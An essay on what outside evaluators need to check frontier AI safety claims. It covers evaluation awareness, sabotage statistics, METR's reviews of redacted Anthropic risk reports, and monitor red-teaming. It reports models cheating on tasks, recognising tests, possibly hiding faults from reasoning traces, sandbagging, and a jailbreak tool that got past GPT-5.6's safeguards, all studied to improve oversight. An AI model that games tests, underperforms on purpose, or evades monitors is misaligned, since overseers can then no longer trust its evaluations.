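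The argument for withholding details also suits the companies that make it, since any secret that slows a dangerous rival also slows ordinary competitors. It may still be true, and outsiders can judge whether a company means it by what the company does when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's compute disclosure counts in its favour because the company accepted a competitive disadvantage. A company is harder to believe if it withholds a method from a regulator, which isn't a competitor, or refuses to share a technique that would make other developers' models safer. Training on human feedback, for example, made models better behaved as well as more useful, so keeping it secret would have made careless developers' models less safe as well as less capable.

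The most serious difficulty is that the argument has no obvious limit. Almost any fact about a good model could save a rival some time, including the fact that a test failed. Anthropic has made some of its redactions for this reason. To limit the argument, a developer would have to identify the kind of method at stake, estimate how much time a rival would save, and explain why that rival couldn't learn it from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer some help by asking how easily outsiders can observe a method, how well it transfers to other models, and how soon someone else is likely to find it. Under such a test, a developer could justify withholding a training trick that leaves no trace in the product, but not a list of the dangers it tested for.

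Strong protection for methods also makes a company harder to examine. At RAND's highest level, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, so few people could see enough to judge a safety claim that depends on several of them. From level 4, RAND's measures include "canary traps", false details planted in documents so that a leak reveals its source. An evaluator who received such a document might base an assessment on those false details. From level 2, RAND's list also includes protection for whistleblowers, so it doesn't treat every disclosure by staff as a threat.

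### How long each secret is likely to matter

The periods below are rough judgements.

| Detail | How long secrecy is likely to matter |
|---|---|
| Network layout, access lists and alarms | As long as the company uses the system |
| Training methods and data recipes | From weeks to years, and longest for methods that outsiders can't observe or test cheaply |
| Weights | Until anyone can download an equally good model, which recently took four to seven months for hacking ability |
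| Reasoning traces in bulk | As long as the model is better than the distiller's own |
| Compute totals and loss records | Probably a few months, until newer models make them out of date |
| Test results and risk arguments | Hardly at all, once the company removes any details of its defences |

Companies keep most of these details secret even after they have lost their value. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training method nearly four years ago, and a rival could probably learn very little from them now.

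## What do outsiders need to see to check a safety claim?

In most safety claims, a developer says that its model can't do something dangerous, that the model has no tendency to do it, that safeguards would stop it, or that the company keeps its promises. An outsider with an ordinary user account can sometimes disprove a claim about a model or its safeguards, but confirming one nearly always takes evidence that only the developer holds.

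*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels, starting with black-box access as the lowest. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators access to all of the model's internal calculations.

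In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and his co-authors distinguished access to a model's internals from access to documents such as training records and incident reports. At the time, most outside audits of leading models relied on questions and answers alone. Casper and his co-authors argued that auditors with the internals can mount stronger attacks, retrain a model to draw out hidden abilities and look for the causes of its behaviour. Auditors with the documents can see how the developer built and tested the model, so they know where to look.

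### When a developer says its model can't do something

Suppose a developer says that its model can't break into a well-defended network. Anyone with an account might be able to refute the claim with a single successful break-in. A hundred failed attempts would do much less to confirm it, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a different prompt.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that models performed up to 59% better in UK AISI's hacking tests when they could process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even the higher score is a lower bound on what the models can do. Results also depend on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes.

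Charnock and colleagues point out further obstacles for evaluators with ordinary access. A released model's guardrails can hide its real abilities, and request limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. To support a claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators need a version that does not refuse requests, a large budget, and the developer's own best methods for getting good work out of the model. Reasoning traces help them tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from real inability.

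Even with such access, a single score can mislead. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model wasn't far ahead of others, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared.

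Outsiders can sometimes check a safety claim without running the tests themselves. OpenAI also asks some of them to review how it tests for and interprets risks. Reviewers could do much of that work from test designs and transcripts, without special access to the model.

### When a developer says its model has no tendency to do something

A model may be able to do something harmful and simply not do it during a test. Take a developer who says that its model doesn't sabotage the code it writes. An evaluator sets the model n independent coding tasks and finds no sabotage. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting

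(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 clean trials.

One sabotaged task would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not always low, since it would allow 13,300 bad exchanges among the 133 million on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

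An evaluator with black-box access can do all of this if the developer allows enough requests. But the evaluator can't infer how the model behaves in real use from test results if the model behaves differently in tests. If the model recognises some tests and behaves perfectly in those, but treats the rest as real use, only the rest are evidence of how it behaves in real use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials out of 30,000 | Highest rate of sabotage in real use that fits a clean run |
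|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The evaluator doesn't know which row applies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure a model's ability to recognise a test when asked. They don't show how often a model suspects a test unprompted or whether it then behaves differently, so the evaluator can't use them to choose a row.

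Evaluation awareness has already spoiled one outside assessment. In January 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Igor Ivanov, reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the evaluator declining to issue an assessment.

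### Repairing the inference

Evaluators who can alter a model's internals may be able to make it worse at recognising tests and then see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published weights. Changing the model's internal calculations lowered its score for recognising tests by 0.12. Attacks meant to get harmful answers then succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. This suggests that the ordinary safety test had made the model look safer than it was. But some of the increase may be a side effect, because the model's accuracy on other tasks also fell modestly.

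Anthropic ran its own tests of this kind on Opus 4.6. Ivanov guesses that Apollo didn't have the access to do the same. Reducing overall evaluation awareness doesn't guarantee a more accurate result, however. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models think about being tested in several ways, with different effects on their behaviour.

Reasoning traces can show which tests a model recognised. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it told the model in effect that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but OpenAI's playbook reports that the traces in 52% of these samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. If an evaluator found the same share in 30,000 clean trials and discarded the affected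 ones, the remaining 14,400 would support a bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 4,800.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't reason step by step said less than 1% of the time that they were being tested, but didn't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it.

A clean trace also means little if the developer trained the model to produce clean traces. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that people can detect misbehaviour better from traces than from actions alone, but warned that different training might remove this advantage. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on traces. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because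 training could have taught it to hide its faults. METR thinks no ordinary pre-release test could settle the question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. A company's logs may cover millions of sessions, but a person or a monitor has to find the bad ones. If a monitor catches a share r of all sabotage and finds none in n sessions, the rate of sabotage is below about 3/(rn). For a million sessions, that bound is about 1 in 167,000 if the monitor catches half of all sabotage, but only about 1 in 3,300 if it catches 1%. A company that reports "no incidents" therefore tells outsiders very little unless it also says what share of sabotage its monitor catches. The monitor is also likely to do worst on sabotage that the model takes care to hide.

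### Asking the developer directly

Only the developer knows whether it trained the reasoning traces and how accurate its monitors are. It also knows how much a new model differs from the last, which matters because evaluators rely on their experience with earlier models. For example, when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it extended the trend from earlier models six months ahead. That projection could have been badly wrong if OpenAI had made a breakthrough or greatly increased its training compute.

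METR therefore began to ask for such facts in an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made it more confident in its test results. METR left the checklist's exact wording out of its public report on that model, as Lucas Sato of METR explained afterwards. It published a later version in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That version asks the developer to confirm ten assumptions and briefly explain each answer. These are the main ones:

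- The developer didn't train the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model has no surprising feature that METR doesn't know about, such as learning during use or a notepad that many copies share.
- The model doesn't do an unusually large amount of hidden calculation between one visible piece of text and the next.
- METR sees the full reasoning traces, and the developer neither rewarded the model for traces that people approve of nor penalised it for reasoning about deception in them.
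- Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, although the developer ran monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance that the developer has seen.

A developer can answer a reviewer's questions falsely or carelessly. To guard against this, METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the company's answers, and arranged to interview staff who hadn't seen them. METR had done only one interview when it finished its review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

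METR learned more from its follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. It later discussed the matter publicly in a system card. Without METR's question, Anthropic might have kept relying on a mistaken belief about its model.

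METR couldn't check every answer. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the increase in training compute since an earlier model, but METR couldn't directly verify the figures. METR hadn't verified OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max either, but it published a summary of them beside the assumptions they supported so that readers could see how much of the conclusion depended on OpenAI's word.

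Publishing most of these answers would do a developer little harm. An attacker gains nothing from knowing whether a company trained its reasoning traces, and a rival learns very little. The compute estimate is more commercially sensitive, though METR could describe the increase in general terms.

### When a developer says its safeguards would work

An outsider with an ordinary account can refute a claim about safeguards by finding a jailbreak. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than a series of coding tasks completed without a failure, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. An evaluator could send 30,000 ordinary harmful requests, see the filter block them all, and learn almost nothing about what an expert would try next.

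OpenAI's playbook says the test should match the attacker. If a company claims to resist experts, the evaluator should use the strongest attack an expert could plausibly mount, with a stated budget. UK AISI did this when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it there after the safeguards had blocked a request. Testing single prompts would not have shown how well the automated attack worked. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is.

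Evaluators also need to know which safeguards they're testing and where those safeguards run. In early 2026, testers of Anthropic's public products could have found every filter working without learning that the filters were off on contractor platforms. To find that out, they would have needed a list of all the ways people could reach the models, with records showing which filters ran on each.

If an internal monitor catches all of 100 randomly chosen examples of planted misbehaviour, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that staff had found. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but decided against it because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were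 meant to detect. An outsider therefore needs to know what a monitor is meant to detect in order to interpret its score.

### When a company says it keeps its promises

Black-box access reveals little about what a company does internally. A customer may notice that a promised system card is missing, but can't see whether managers overruled the safety team, whether staff reported an incident or whether the company uses a more dangerous model in-house. Auditors need to compare the company's policies with its records and talk to the people who carry out those policies.

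*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | What auditors can use | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model with filters on or off, reasoning traces and some documents, over weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
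| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews, over months | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models' internals, training data, continuous monitoring and any relevant employee, over years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
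| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote in January 2026, level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4, which borrows from arms control, by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

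They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. A company may protect its public product well but leave copies of its weights exposed elsewhere. Even a small change, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can make earlier findings wrong. At level 2, auditors therefore check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed.

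Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI companies, so they may favour more auditing. But the levels make weak audits easier to recognise, because a company that passes a three-week test at level 1 can't reasonably present the result as proof that it follows its safety policy.

### How much access is enough?

Brundage and colleagues set their levels by judgement. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and gave each one a combination of resources

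r = (ℓ, n, p).

Here ℓ is how far into the model the auditor can see, counted in layers inward from its output, n is the number of queries, and p is the size of the probe, which the researchers use as their measure of compute. They tried several probe designs and recorded P(r), the best score for each combination of ℓ, n and p. Where two combinations get the same score, an auditor could, for example, accept more data in place of deeper access.

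The first audit tested for fairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that each made a yes-or-no prediction, and the probes estimated how much those predictions differed on average between two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the probes' average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a property of the model's outputs, which anyone can measure with enough queries.

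Deeper access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who could see only the final prediction scored 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries they had or how large their probe was. Adding the model's raw score raised their score by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05.

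The last experiment tested whether probes could tell lies from honest replies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On average, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probes' score, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, who scored 0.90. Auditors with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

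This is encouraging for a developer worried about secrecy, because an auditor might get most of the benefit from one layer's calculations, without a copy of the weights. But the lies came from models instructed to deceive. When the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases to about 0.5. Deeper access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned features of the training examples rather than of lying in general. An auditor looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen yet can't rely on the higher scores.

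The value of access also varied between models. The probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model when given only the text of the replies, so a rule based on one model could give auditors too little access to another. The experiments on fairness and cheating used tiny models with five inputs each. Many of the charts show the best of 64 runs, which overstates the probes' typical performance. Goyal and colleagues present P(r) as a lower bound because a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

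None of the three experiments tested access to training data or documents, but Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access did not. METR questioned this kind of result in its review of Anthropic's report, arguing that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and that finding them was little evidence of whether auditors would catch rarer or subtler misalignment.

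### What independent researchers need

Auditors can read secret material and publish a verdict on one company's claim. Independent alignment researchers study how to make AI systems in general pursue the aims people intend, and they need results that others can repeat and build on. Access under a non-disclosure agreement is of limited use to them if they can't publish how they reached their findings.

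If a company publishes only the final score from a safety test, outsiders can't spot errors in how the score was measured. For example, earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and used them to measure evaluation awareness in others. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in the answers depended on which model had written the transcript, when ideally none of it should have. They released their code and transcripts, and designed their test to need only black-box access.

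OpenAI has released data and code from its work on monitoring reasoning traces so that others can run the same tests. Publishing a method also lets outsiders spot weak research. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI criticized many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

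Outside researchers who want to study a model's internals mostly have to use models with published weights. The experiment on suppressing evaluation awareness used a model with only 8 billion weights, and its result may not hold for the largest closed models. Developers can run the same experiment on their best models, but outsiders learn the result only if the developers publish it.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. These accounts don't show how much important work is missing, and outsiders have no way to count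 it.

Companies have several possible reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said it removed details of its training and internal research from the 2025 risk report to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. A method for supervising advanced models may also help a rival build more capable ones. Some small or negative results stay unpublished because they don't seem worth the weeks it takes to write them up. Bad publicity is another deterrent, since a company that reports an alarming test result may get worse headlines than a rival that never ran the test.

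Critics of this secrecy worry that companies will waste time repeating each other's work, and that careless developers will lack methods that could make their models safer. A company might also keep a safety method to itself as a selling point. Something similar seems to happen with self-driving cars, where Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Companies could share research privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which would help its members but not independent researchers.

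Fear of misuse may justify withholding a recipe for making a model misaligned, but it doesn't justify withholding the code for a harmless test or evidence that a monitoring method failed. If publishing the full experiment would reveal a valuable training method, the company can often repeat the experiment on a model with published weights and release that version. Outsiders could then check the experimental method, though not the company's result on its own model.

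### Which evidence serves which claim

| Evidence | The model can't do X | The model has no tendency to do X | Safeguards would stop X | The company does what it says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | One success refutes the claim | One bad act refutes the claim, but clean runs prove little if the model recognises tests | One jailbreak refutes the claim | Little use |
| Versions without refusals or filters | Essential | Useful for comparison | Show what each layer adds | Little use |
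| Full reasoning traces | Help reveal deliberate failure | Show some of the tests the model recognised | Help testers find weak points | Little use |
| Model internals | Allow retraining to draw out hidden abilities | Allow tests with less evaluation awareness | Allow stronger attacks | Help confirm which model the company deployed |
| Training records | Show whether training hid an ability | Show whether clean traces mean anything | Show what the safeguards learned to block | Show whether the company trained the model as it said |
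| Monitor accuracy and incident records | Show abilities that appeared in real use | Give meaning to "no incidents" | Essential for monitoring | Show whether staff found and reported problems |
| Deployment records | Show which tools the model has | Show where the model could cause harm | Show where safeguards run | Essential |
| Decision records and staff interviews | Show whether the company left out a bad result | Help check answers about training | Show who can switch safeguards off | Essential |
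| Published methods and code | Let others repeat the test | Let others find flaws in the test | Let others repeat harmless tests | Let others check published results |

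## What did outside reviewers learn from the evidence the public could not see?

Since 2025, METR has read evidence about AI risk that developers kept from the public, and has published its conclusions. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which writes reports on the risks from its models and removes some passages before publication. METR saw those passages, so it could say whether they mattered.

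METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out the wording of METR's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some background to an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. According to Sato, none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

### Four tests for a redaction

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data or deliberately do poor safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full report and the redacted version, and asked for public comment on the redactions.

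METR applied four tests:

- Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reasons it gave in public fit the passages it removed?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do any of the removed passages bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the company?

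Anthropic had removed details of its training and internal research, as well as passages on how it filters training data and how one generation of models differs from the next. METR agreed that the redactions fitted the company's two stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, although the only specific harm it described was that competitors would plausibly benefit. It found the redactions fairly small and the balance reasonable. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, so METR could assure readers that nothing else was missing.

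Two of the removed items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more calculation, so a modest increase suggests that the new model is only modestly more capable. The other item described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and METR relied on it when agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low. METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold both. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR, but it did not publish the figure.

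Some of the evidence that lowered METR's confidence was not in the report. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have misaligned habits it could act on without reasoning about them in words, so its reasoning traces would show no sign of them. Anthropic privately admitted that training had put some pressure on the traces, which made this more plausible. METR still agreed that the risk was low, given the model's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models.

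The review also improved Anthropic's public report. METR's earlier draft listed six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant objections and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

### What private answers changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR checked these reasons against the removed text. It found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and it would have added "operational security" as a reason for removing the public safety passage. It thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about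 the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in private. The answers had more effect than the redacted passages.

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
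| Whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power | More results from an automated scan of the tasks, and a basic human check of the 4% that the scan had missed | A significant objection became a minor one |
| Why the model refused less safety research work than earlier models | The cause of the change | METR dropped an objection |
| Whether the model reasons openly when it decides to cheat | In one test, it generally does | METR dropped an objection |
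| How well the model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention | The test had flaws, and the model is probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported | Slightly less worry about the model, slightly more about Anthropic's other experiments |
| How similar the model is to its predecessor, Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes in scale and training | Less trust in the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 as evidence about Opus 4.6 |

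Private evidence therefore didn't always make the company look worse. In the fourth case, the published result had made the model look more dangerous than it probably was. In the last case, Anthropic had told the public that the two models were "sufficiently similar", but METR doubted this after seeing the private details.

METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have put these answers in its report, so a count of five redactions leaves out much of what the public couldn't see. METR also reworded one of its own objections to reveal less about the changes between the two models.

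METR also used public evidence. It wrote that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It also caught an overstatement by comparing the risk report with the model's system card. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff it surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Any careful reader could have raised this objection, because Anthropic had published both the survey result and how the answers had changed.

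### A report with no redactions

A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that AI systems take over research and development and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic had made no redactions for METR to comment on. But METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave these out.

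METR found the evidence in the report inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without other evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

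That month METR also published a study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full reasoning traces, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to find and stop.

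METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is limited because METR itself decided what was important and did not tell readers when companies removed interesting details that merely supported its main claims. Companies could also have information about them anonymized.

METR acknowledged that it had accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it contested only some of the redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers will learn little from the report about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

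### Monitoring looked weaker from inside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others are about what would happen if a model misbehaved, and Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models and tests the monitors.

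METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says these examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

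The withheld examples therefore weakened one part of Anthropic's argument but did not change METR's conclusion. For later models, similar examples may change the conclusion. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a company has to rely on its safeguards to show that the risk is low, and readers of the public version would overestimate those safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report and hadn't yet received the closer access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

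Anthropic had a stronger security reason to withhold the monitoring examples than most of what it removed from earlier reports, because describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. The company could still have told the public that the examples gave a less favourable picture, without describing them.

Other tests suggest that weaknesses in monitoring are common. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in which outsiders attacked a company's internal monitoring with its permission. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system. Later that year, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. In both exercises, the testers found several weaknesses that the companies had not known about.

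### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's next assessment covered Anthropic as a whole. METR wanted to know how much of the company's AI development work AI was already doing. If that share keeps growing, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than safeguards and laws can adapt.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems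 or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on this index had risen before and after October 2025:

growth rate since October 2025 ÷ growth rate before ≈ 1.9.

METR's estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only statistical error in one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable methods. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate was "around twice" the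 earlier rate for well-specified tasks, though it said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

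The index was only part of the evidence, and readers saw little of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

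One of the missing parts is the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is among its most alarming findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Public readers therefore cannot check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck.

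Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index does. He may be right, and he says METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Seeing that evidence might therefore not settle the matter.

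The assessment let METR publish scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that, with only the public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders already had some evidence of the acceleration, since an earlier Anthropic system card had put it at about 1.7.

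### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had made its own statement about the speed-up in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

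Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

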